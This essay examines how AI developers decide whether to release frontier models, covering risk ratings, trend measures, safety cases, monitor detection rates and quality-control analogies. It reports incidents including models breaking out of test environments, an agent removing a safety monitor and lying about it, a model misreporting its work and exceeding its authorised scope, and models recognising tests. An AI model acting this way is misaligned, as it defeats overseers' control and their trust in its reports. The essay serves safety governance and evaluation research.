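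The rating for biological risk also worsened. Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it assessed the risk in its February report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts this as a retroactive worsening of the rating for known types of weapon. The ratings for two of the four threat models therefore worsened between February and August, though neither went above "low".

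Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September with the worse rating. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, but it wasn't slowing development broadly. It paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A one-step rise near the bottom of the scale probably shouldn't stop a release by itself, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a rating that would.

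### Numbers that could form a series

A developer could put at least four kinds of number beside the verbal ratings. The most familiar is a misbehaviour rate, the share of tasks in which a model does something harmful or forbidden. Developers already publish many of these. For example, OpenAI compared how often Astra and its predecessor attacked the surrounding infrastructure, and AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* cites a 0.3% rate of attempted destructive actions by the final version of Mythos.

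AISTR also points out that such a rate can improve while the risk gets worse. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but people give it more freedom and rely on it more, so each mistake can do more damage. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of a million tasks and each failure costs $100, for a total of $1 million. If its successor misbehaves in 0.3% of the same number of tasks, a 70% drop, but each failure costs $1,000, the total triples to $3 million.

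Another candidate is the amount of expert time or money needed to defeat a safeguard. This is often more useful than the share of attacks that a filter stops, since a single reliable jailbreak can spread to thousands of people within a day. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed, which amounts to a non-regression test. But its policy doesn't require it to publish how much time or money it takes to break them, and OpenAI's headline figure for Astra was a refusal rate.

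A developer could also track the share of violations that its monitors detect. Nobody knows how many real violations the monitors miss, so testers have to plant some. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted violations and flag 45 real ones over the same period, the developer can estimate that about 50 real violations took place. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted violations resemble the real ones, and those of a model that hides its actions skilfully may look quite different. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes evaluations of the automated monitoring of its models' internal use, so Anthropic already has the beginnings of a series it could track.

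The last candidate is the number of incidents per million uses, which comes closest to the accident rates that other industries track. Anthropic reported finding the first three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about 21 incidents per million transcripts. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found no further cases as serious, which gives a rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 0.008 per million.

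The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they cover almost the same events. Neither is wrong, but the first is closer to the risk of running a hacking test with an accidental internet connection, and the second to the risk of running a model at all. A developer could make its record look far better by scanning more harmless transcripts, so it would have to decide which transcripts to include before it started counting. These models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, so neither rate applies to ordinary customers.

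### Whether words can show a trend

Anthropic says its risk reports quantify risk, but their main conclusions are expressed in words, which so far have made a poor trend metric.

The scale is too coarse to show small changes. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen, but not by enough to change the rating from "very low". The ratings are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". Two months later, the difference between those two ratings was the main news in the risk report.

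Readers disagree about where some of the ratings started. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. But ai.rud.is describes the rating as staying at "low" from February to August, though held with less conviction because the models had reached the top of the best task-based tests.

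The definitions have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) called the misalignment category "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and its February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed "sabotage". The August report's heading was misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research between the two reports. It may have had good reasons for these changes, but each makes comparisons over time less reliable.

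Defenders of the ratings can point to the reasoning behind them. The August report breaks the argument about misalignment into eight main claims, so a critic can say which one is wrong and why. For example, Anthropic claims that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists.

This helps readers criticize the assessment but doesn't help them much to measure the risk. Suppose "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.4% if "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of misalignment, and 2% if it means 5%. Anthropic could hold either view, or move from one to the other, and still use the same words.

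The defence of vague risk tolerances is stronger here, because an overall probability of 0.4% would be a guess that looked precise, so a verbal rating is more honest. But Anthropic could report the measurable parts, such as filter strength and detection rates, in the same units every time. It could also re-rate the previous period whenever it changes a definition, so readers could compare at least two consecutive ratings on the same basis.

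### The developer as its own grader

The more serious objection is that Anthropic assesses its own risk and then decides what to do about it. Its incentives became stronger on 19 November 2026, when it began selling shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The problem extends beyond Anthropic. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough (thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His resignation gives outsiders reason to doubt that better reports will be enough.

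Karnofsky admits that the policy doesn't force Anthropic to write a good report. But he expects outsiders to compare what companies publish, and companies to compete more on the quality of their reports and roadmaps than on the wording of their policies. This requires several companies to publish comparable reports. It also requires people with the time to read them, and the August report is 186 pages long.

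Anthropic's publications so far give his answer some support. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind after reading the August report, because it contained alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. A company interested only in looking good would probably not have disclosed that it went eleven months without its biological filters. But thezvi's view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't check from the report alone.

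Outside reviewers can check more of it, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly, although the policy doesn't yet require such reviews. METR (2026) saw an unredacted text of the Opus 4.6 report. It reviewed one version from February and another from 3 March, and expected Anthropic to make the public version consistent with the later one.

METR has been willing to disagree. It found that the February report didn't adequately support its claim about automated research and that the argument had significant problems with rigour. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

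The reviewers' access has varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. For the November review, Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any of its findings depended on the redacted material.

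These reviews make it harder for Anthropic to publish a badly argued rating without anyone noticing. Anthropic still assigns the rating, and a reviewer who disagrees can publish an objection but can't change the rating or delay a release.

METR has also tried doing the assessment itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, over one month from 16 February. The companies took part voluntarily, and the study covered only one type of risk. But if METR repeated it every few months with the same method, the results would be comparable over time and between companies, and no company would be assessing itself.

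## The case for gates that use trend measures

A developer can also keep the gate but base its criterion partly on how the measure has changed over time. The developer still fixes the rule before the test, and someone still has the authority to stop a release. Supporters think a gate based only on the current level reacts too late, and that developers may not act on a trend unless it is tied to a gate.

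Suppose the developers in the two invented series won't release a model if its rate of harmful output is above 5% or is more than one percentage point higher than its predecessor's. A2 passes. A3's rate is within the limit at 4%, but A3 fails because that rate rose by two points. This rule therefore stops series A one release earlier than the simple gate did. The rule also stops B3, which had improved but was still above 5%.

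### Level and change in nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulators have used a rule of this kind since 1998. An operator that wants to change how it runs a plant, for example by testing a backup generator less often, can use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 to argue that the added risk is acceptable. The guide sets limits on both the total expected frequency of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel) and the increase in that frequency, measured per reactor per year.

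| Increase in core-damage frequency | Condition on the total | Normal response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | None | The regulator doesn't consider the change |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | The regulator considers the change |
| Less than 1 in 1 million | No calculation needed, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 | The regulator considers the change |

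A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radiation before people nearby can be protected.

For example, suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 and its operator proposes a change that would add 0.5 in 100,000. The regulator would consider it. After ten such changes, the total would reach 1 in 10,000, and the regulator would normally consider only very small increases from then on. Now suppose the operator of a safer plant, at 1 in 100,000, proposes a change that would add 2 in 100,000. The regulator normally wouldn't consider an increase that large, even though the plant would still be safer than the first one.

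Besides doing the arithmetic, the regulator checks that the plant keeps several layers of protection and enough safety margin, and that the operator will monitor the effects of the change.

This structure would help with the "boiling frog" problem in AI releases. A developer could argue that a model adds little marginal risk, but the argument would succeed only if absolute risk also stayed under a set limit. In the earlier example, a release that raised the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster from 3% to 3.1% would fail any absolute limit below 3.1%.

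The figures are much harder to copy, because nuclear engineers can build their estimates partly from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave nuclear power as an example of an industry with regular, extensive risk assessments and warned that AI could easily take decades to reach that maturity. Until then, a developer could apply limits on level and change to things it can measure, such as how long a filter withstands attack. Those limits would be useful, but they would apply to something less meaningful than the chance of a disaster.

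### Doubled progress as a threshold

Anthropic has written a rate of change into one of its thresholds. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably results from automated research.

Progress counts as dramatic only if it is at double the rate Anthropic would expect and double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

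Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these gains have the same effect as using 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power with the old algorithms. Two years at that pace bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means a factor of 81 in one year, not 2 × 9 = 18.

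The higher of the two baselines sets the threshold. If Anthropic expected a factor of 9 but had once sustained a factor of 12 without AI's help, progress would have to reach 12 × 12 = 144. Using the higher baseline guards against mistaking an ordinary good spell for a change in how research works. Anthropic also leaves out periods in which AI contributed a lot. If it instead compared each year only with the one before, progress could speed up by 30% a year indefinitely and never count as doubled.

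Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects, without waiting a full year for proof. As of September 2026, it had found no sustained doubling.

Even if the company did find an acceleration, it would have to work out the cause. Suppose progress doubles in a year when the company also hires twice as many researchers and buys far more chips. Nobody can rerun the year without AI to see what would have happened. The policy therefore requires only that automation plausibly made a large contribution. This is a sensible standard, because proof might arrive after the acceleration had already done damage. But two honest people could disagree about what is plausible for the same year.

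Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough either, according to the policy, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. A company could come to depend heavily on AI in its research without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic made a related choice explicit in July. If a chip shortage would have slowed progress from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, but research done by AI keeps it at 9, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, because a factor of 9 would otherwise have taken two years. Under version 3.4, this doesn't cross the threshold, because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might well continue as it is, with AI making up for slowdowns elsewhere. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it leaves the company exposed if chips become plentiful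 again, because the acceleration could then appear all at once.

Crossing the threshold also has limited consequences. It can trigger the outside review and the conditional promise to delay that Anthropic already attaches to extremely capable models. Anthropic further promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay its own work until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, doubled progress doesn't require the company to stop anything.

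The policy says it may make sense to add earlier or easier thresholds with milder requirements. Adding them would probably help more than refining the definition of doubling. For example, a 50% acceleration could trigger an outside review while the company still had time to act on the findings.

An older version of the policy used change more modestly, to decide when to test. From October 2024, Anthropic had to do a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after initial training. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months if effective compute grows 9 times a year, and less than four months if it grows 81 times a year. A rule like this makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, even if no one has established why it sped up.

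### A ceiling on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another way to combine the approaches. Developers would track a single measure of their models' ability and agree on a level that none of them would exceed until they could monitor AI better.

The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures Pachocki published, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. He expects more such abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

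If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%. At 0.76 the probability is about 47%, and at 0.69 about 50%. These improvements look small, which is a good reason to check the record of what models could do at each level before choosing a limit. The record would also help a developer anticipate reaching the limit. If the agreed limit were 0.71, a company whose last three models scored 0.80, 0.77 and 0.74 would know that the next one might reach it.

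Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* backed the use of perplexity alongside other evaluations. It suggested that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This form of the rule is useful because the trend shows when the threshold is near, and a separate test of safeguards determines whether the developer may continue.

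But perplexity doesn't measure danger. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't translate directly into skill at particular tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without its perplexity falling. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing the limit. Companies also test on different texts. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

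The monitoring milestone is also vague. Pachocki suggested a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, but he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, developers would know roughly when to stop but not what would allow them to resume.

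### GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor

A developer can also compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier.

The new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi quotes. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second a "scope authorization" problem.

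The model had improved in another way by becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For example, an agent may need a file it has no permission to open. If it gives up, the user may call it lazy, but if it gets around the restriction, it has exceeded its authority. The best response is usually to ask, but training that rewards finishing the job may not teach a model to do that.

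Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This suggests a fixed standard, but Jain gave no number. If OpenAI had set one in advance, such as no more than one unauthorised action in 1,000 tasks, the comparison with GPT-6 Astra and the improvement on laziness would be irrelevant. Outsiders could also hold the company to the same number next time.

The Journal's account sounds more like a non-regression test. Such a test is easy to adopt because people don't have to agree on how much deception is acceptable, only that there shouldn't be more of it. But its strictness depends entirely on the predecessor, and GPT-6 Astra wasn't a very demanding standard. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its GPT-6 Astra agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, as The Vanguard USA reported. A successor that did this slightly less often would pass the test.

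Small declines can also accumulate. Suppose a developer lets each release raise the rate of dishonest reports by up to half a percentage point, because differences that small may be chance. Ten releases could then raise the rate by five points without any of them failing the gate. Comparing each model with the best earlier one, instead of the latest, would prevent this.

A strict test on every measure can block a new model that is as safe as the old one. If a developer compares two equally safe models on 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a false decline, the chance of at least one false decline is 64%. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which measures can block a release and how large a decline must be to block it.

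The decision may also have been a judgement about the model as a whole. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, saying in effect that the model wouldn't have been good for users. On this reading, people at OpenAI weighed more deception and overreach against less laziness and judged the result worse. They could weigh the same facts differently if a rival had just launched something better.

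OpenAI seems most likely to have made a judgement based mainly on the regression. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which would hardly matter if the model had failed a fixed limit. But all three explanations lead to the same decision here, so this case can't show which is correct. A more revealing case would be a model that was worse than its predecessor but within a published limit, or one that had improved but was still over the limit.

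Holding the model back also lost OpenAI fairly little beyond the release itself. The company plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to train it further with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The episode shows that a company will sometimes hold back a more capable model because its behaviour has got worse, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do with no replacement coming.

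### Safety cases with indicators

Comparing a model with its predecessor gives a developer evidence at release. The developer can use that evidence in a safety case, as part of a wider argument that reviewers can revisit at several points in the model's life.

OpenAI has begun to build such a structure. In its September post on safety cases, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to thezvi's summary, the approvers would be the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and there would be a role for dissenting views. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a model wasn't limited to one level of management.

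Those guidelines covered only training. For later stages, OpenAI requires safety reviews before internal use and before outside release. In November, OpenAI said that it evaluates the model and the safeguards together in each review. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, though "may" leaves open which decisions reach the board.

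It is also unclear how these reviews will fit with OpenAI's capability thresholds. In August, the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't seem to have appeared by the start of December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the existing version dates from December 2023 and that the company thinks it no longer suits the systems it is building. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but this explains how its practices meet legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI was still using the existing Preparedness Framework in September, when it rated Astra Critical for cyber capability.

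A safety case can go out of date between reviews. UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and similar products, addresses this by having developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety cases. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and if the measurement crosses its limit, the claim no longer has the support it needs.

Suppose a carmaker claims that its vehicle reliably detects pedestrians, and its safety case assumes the vehicle will miss no more than one in a million. If road data show it misses three in a million, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, perhaps because the pedestrians stepped back in time. The carmaker then has to fix the vehicle, restrict where it drives or produce a better argument. A count of crashes would reveal the same problem later, after people had been hurt.

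An AI developer could do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will assess four claims, listed below with invented indicators and limits.

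| Claim | Possible indicator | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage subversion | Sampled training tasks that rewarded a model for getting round a control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strong tests don't draw out subversion | Attempts at subversion in adversarial tests | 1 in 10,000 |
| Models haven't attempted subversion in internal use | Confirmed attempts | 0 |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Planted examples that monitors catch | At least 95% |

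A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, whether or not it caused harm. The fourth indicator could give earlier warning. If monitors caught 99% of planted examples in one month, 98% in the next and 96% in the third, the claim would still hold, but the developer should start looking for the cause. With only 100 examples a month, a decline this size could be chance, so the developer should also plant more. If the rate then fell to 94%, the safety case would lose part of its support and the model would have to go back to review.

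Apollo's pilot will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It won't produce a series of comparable measurements by itself. The developer or a later assessor would have to repeat the measurements in the same way.

OpenAI's September guidelines already contain one indicator of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds". If a model recognises half of its tests, its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere. This weakens every claim that relies on the tests, even if the scores haven't changed.

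### Does the combination have the faults of both?

A sceptic could say that adding a trend to a gate combines the weaknesses of both. A trend is useful only if the definitions stay the same, but a gate encourages people to argue about definitions, since a definition may decide whether they can release a model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research gives this objection some support. In April 2026 the company revised how it applies the threshold, and in July it revised the threshold again. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes make its February and August risk reports harder to compare, although there is no evidence that the company made the changes to help a model pass, and the July change addressed a real question.

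Karnofsky's 2024 article defends this kind of revision. He argued that companies should adopt imperfect rules early and improve them, and that critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This is good advice for writing a gate, but changing the definitions makes a trend harder to track. A developer can reduce this conflict by applying both the old and new definitions for at least one release. If a model fails under the old definition and passes under the new one, the developer should have to explain why publicly.

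Adding trend conditions to a gate also leaves more room for discretion, because someone has to choose which earlier model to compare against, how long the baseline should be and how to explain any change. But a simple gate also requires many choices, such as which test to use and how much effort to put into elicitation. A trend at least keeps earlier results on record, which makes a convenient choice easier to notice.

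The effect on errors depends on how the developer combines the conditions. Suppose a test of level and a test of change each clear 20% of dangerous models and stop 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Stop the model if either test fails | 4% | 19% |
| Stop the model only if both tests fail | 36% | 1% |

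Combining a level test with a trend test reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If failing either test stops a release, far fewer dangerous models pass, but nearly twice as many safe models fail. If a model is stopped only when it fails both tests, the reverse happens, and the developer releases more dangerous models than it would with one test. The stricter rule helps less if the tests' mistakes aren't independent. For example, a model that hides its abilities in an evaluation will distort both its measured level and its apparent change since the last model.

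Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses the cautious arrangement, since too large an increase in risk can block a change even when the total risk is low. Anthropic's test for accelerating progress is less cautious. Progress must exceed two baselines, automation must be a plausible cause, and further acceleration must seem likely, so a mistaken "no" on any of these leaves the threshold uncrossed. The separate condition about replacing its researchers partly offsets this, because meeting that condition is enough by itself to cross the threshold. Anthropic could make the rule more cautious by treating doubled progress as a crossing unless it could show that something other than AI had caused it. This would restore the burden of proof that its 2025 policy placed on the company.

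## What quality assurance in manufacturing and software suggests

Factories had to make release decisions long before AI developers did. A fuse manufacturer has to decide whether today's batch is good enough to ship and also wants to know whether the production line is getting worse. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed separate methods for these two problems in the 1920s. Engineers later added ways to track how a product improves during testing and to decide when a team should stop releasing changes.

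### Deciding from a sample

Testing every item in a batch is often too slow or expensive, and some tests, such as blowing a fuse, destroy the item. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample and accepts the whole batch if no more than a set number of items fail. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) described this as putting "a definite barrier" in the path of defective material.

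Suppose an AI developer borrows the method, giving a model 100 randomly chosen requests and passing it if no more than two answers are harmful. Whether the model passes depends partly on luck. The operating characteristic curve shows the chance of passing at each true failure rate.

To find a point on the curve, the developer adds the chances of getting zero, one and two failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in n tests is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 tests and a failure rate of 1%, the three chances are 36.6%, 37.0% and 18.5%, so the model passes about 92% of the time. For a factory, NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* also assumes that the batch is so large that removing the sample hardly changes what is left.

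| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 4% | 23% |
| 5% | 12% |

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. If the developer considers a 1% failure rate good and a 5% failure rate bad, the producer's risk is 8% and the consumer's risk is 12%. In a release decision, these are the chances of a false fail and a false pass.

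A gate that allows two failures in 100 test requests appears to set a 2% limit, but a model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass 42% of the time. Allowing four failures in 200 requests appears to set the same limit, but a model with a 1% failure rate would pass 95% of the time and one with a 5% rate only 3% of the time. A developer that announces a pass should therefore also publish how many tests it ran and how many failures it allowed, because without those numbers nobody can tell how easily a bad model could have passed.

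A rule that allows no failures isn't necessarily stricter than one that allows some. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared several plans for inspecting batches of 1,000 items. Under every plan, a batch with 3% defective items had a 10% chance of passing. If a batch failed, inspectors had to check all the remaining items, so failing a good batch created a lot of work. The table shows the results for a factory whose usual defect rate is 0.45%.

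| Items sampled | Failures allowed | Good batches that fail | Average items inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | Under 0.1% | 325 |

The plan that allows no failures protects customers against a batch with 3% defective items as well as the plan that allows six. It also fails more than a quarter of good batches, because it tests so few items that a single unlucky draw decides the result. An AI developer that insists on a perfect score on a short test would have the same problem, and its staff might soon look for reasons to ignore the failures.

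Dodge and Romig used the number of failures only to decide whether to accept a batch, take another sample or inspect everything, not to estimate the batch's quality. This makes acceptance sampling a pure gate, with the weakness that critics of AI gates complain about. Cook (2022), in *Military Standard 105*, points out that recording only whether batches passed throws away information about how many items failed.

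One version of the American military's sampling standard adjusts the gate to a supplier's record. If an inspector rejects two out of five consecutive batches, the next ones face a tightened test, which usually has the same sample size but allows fewer failures. The normal test returns after five acceptances in a row. Cook stresses that a design like this can adapt without letting anyone improvise, because the rules for adapting are fixed beforehand.

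An AI developer could do this too. If two of its last five models had failed the 100-request test, it could allow the next one a single failure instead of two. A model with a 5% failure rate would then pass only 4% of the time, down from 12%, but a model with a 1% failure rate would fail the test 26% of the time, up from 8%. This seems a fair tradeoff for a developer with a poor recent record, and the developer could make the change without agreeing with anyone about what caused the earlier failures.

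Dodge and Romig also offered a way to limit the average defect rate across all the batches customers receive. With the 100-item plan, this average never rises above about 1.4%, however bad the supplier is, because the worst batches nearly all fail and inspectors then replace every defective item in them. An AI developer can't repair a failed model by finding and replacing every bad answer. A good average over ten releases would also do little to make up for a disaster caused by one of them.

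### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, a colleague of Dodge's, studied the production process itself. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), he called a process controlled if past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. He pointed out that nobody can write the letter "a" twice in exactly the same way. Much of the variation in a process comes from many small causes that aren't worth tracking down, which he called chance causes. Other variation has an assignable cause, such as a worn tool, that an engineer can find and remove.

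A control chart helps engineers tell the two apart. They plot a measurement in time order, draw a line at its average, and add control limits three standard deviations above and below that line. For a failure rate p measured on n items, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n).

In one of Shewhart's examples, monthly defect rates averaged 1.09% over a year, and the upper limit was about 2.5%. The rates for May and October were above that limit, and engineers later found at least some of the causes. The rate fell from 3.01% in May to 0.60% in June. A manager who compared only those two months would have seen an 80% improvement, when the rate had just returned to its usual range after an abnormal May.

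Shewhart chose limits of three standard deviations because experience suggested that they were economical. Engineers would look for trouble that didn't exist if the limits were narrower, and miss real trouble if they were wider. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 3 in 1,000 fall outside the limits by chance. He acknowledged that the best limits might differ between products.

An AI developer loses much more than a telephone company by missing a warning, so it has good reason to use narrower limits. Setting them at two standard deviations would raise the false alarm rate to about 5 in 100. That rate is acceptable because a point outside the limits only calls for an investigation. It would not be if each false alarm blocked a release.

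Specification limits come from what the customer needs, and inspectors use them to judge items already made. Control limits come from past measurements of the process, and engineers use them to decide whether to look for a fault that could affect future items. An item can be outside the control limits and still be fit to sell.

In the invented series A, the first two models had harmful-output rates of 1% and 2%. With 1,000 random requests per model, their average of 1.5% would put the upper control limit at about 2.7%. A3's rate of 4% passes the 5% gate, which is a specification limit, but exceeds the control limit. A control limit based on only two models is uncertain, but A3 exceeds it by enough that the developer should find out what changed before building A4.

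Series B is the opposite case. Suppose the second developer's earlier models averaged 6%, which would put the control limits at about 3.7% and 8.3%. B1, B2 and B3 scored 7%, 6% and 5.5%, all inside the limits, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. This developer gave each model the same requests, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise. The process is in control, but it reliably produces models that should fail the gate.

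If nothing about series B changed, about one model in ten would score 5% or lower by chance. A developer that could test each model on up to five fresh samples would get at least one pass about 40% of the time. Limiting the number of retests is therefore as important as setting the threshold.

Points inside the control limits can also be a warning. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* explains that engineers would want to know why if the first 25 points fell above the centre line and the last five fell below it. A sudden improvement deserves the same attention as a sudden decline. For example, when Astra did not repeat its predecessor's attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, OpenAI had a reason to check whether the new model had simply recognised the tests.

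A control chart doesn't help much with small samples. Shewhart cited unpublished work on groups of four measurements, in which his method detected a difference of one standard deviation only 4% of the time. Basing limits entirely on past performance is also dangerous, because people can come to see a known fault as normal, as NASA did with the booster seals before the Challenger launch. A developer that used control limits without a specification limit could end up with models that are predictably unsafe.

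### Deming's advice about inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who built on Shewhart's work, thought that factories relied too much on inspection. He told managers to build quality into the product so that they wouldn't need mass inspection. Hunter reprints this advice in *Deming's 14 Points for Management*, along with Deming's objection to numerical targets. Deming believed that most causes of poor quality lie in the system and that workers can't do much about them.

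For AI, this means paying more attention to how developers train models and less to the final test. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding not to release it, but its plan to train the base model further is closer to what Deming recommended. If a developer found that a kind of training task taught models to overstep their authority, it could remove those tasks and improve every later model.

Anthropic's experience only partly supports Deming's view of targets. The ASL-3 target helped its staff build classifiers, but the security target for the next level produced little urgency. Deming also urged managers to "drive out fear", which fits Karnofsky's argument about candour.

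Under Dodge and Romig's plans, a factory with a poor process kept failing the sample test and had to inspect whole batches, which was expensive. They reported that this pushed factories to control quality during production, which is a good answer to the claim that inspection distracts from improving production. A gate can likewise give a developer a reason to fix its training, provided that failing the gate would set the developer back more than fixing the training would. Deming argued against depending on inspection, and a developer can accept his argument while keeping the gate.

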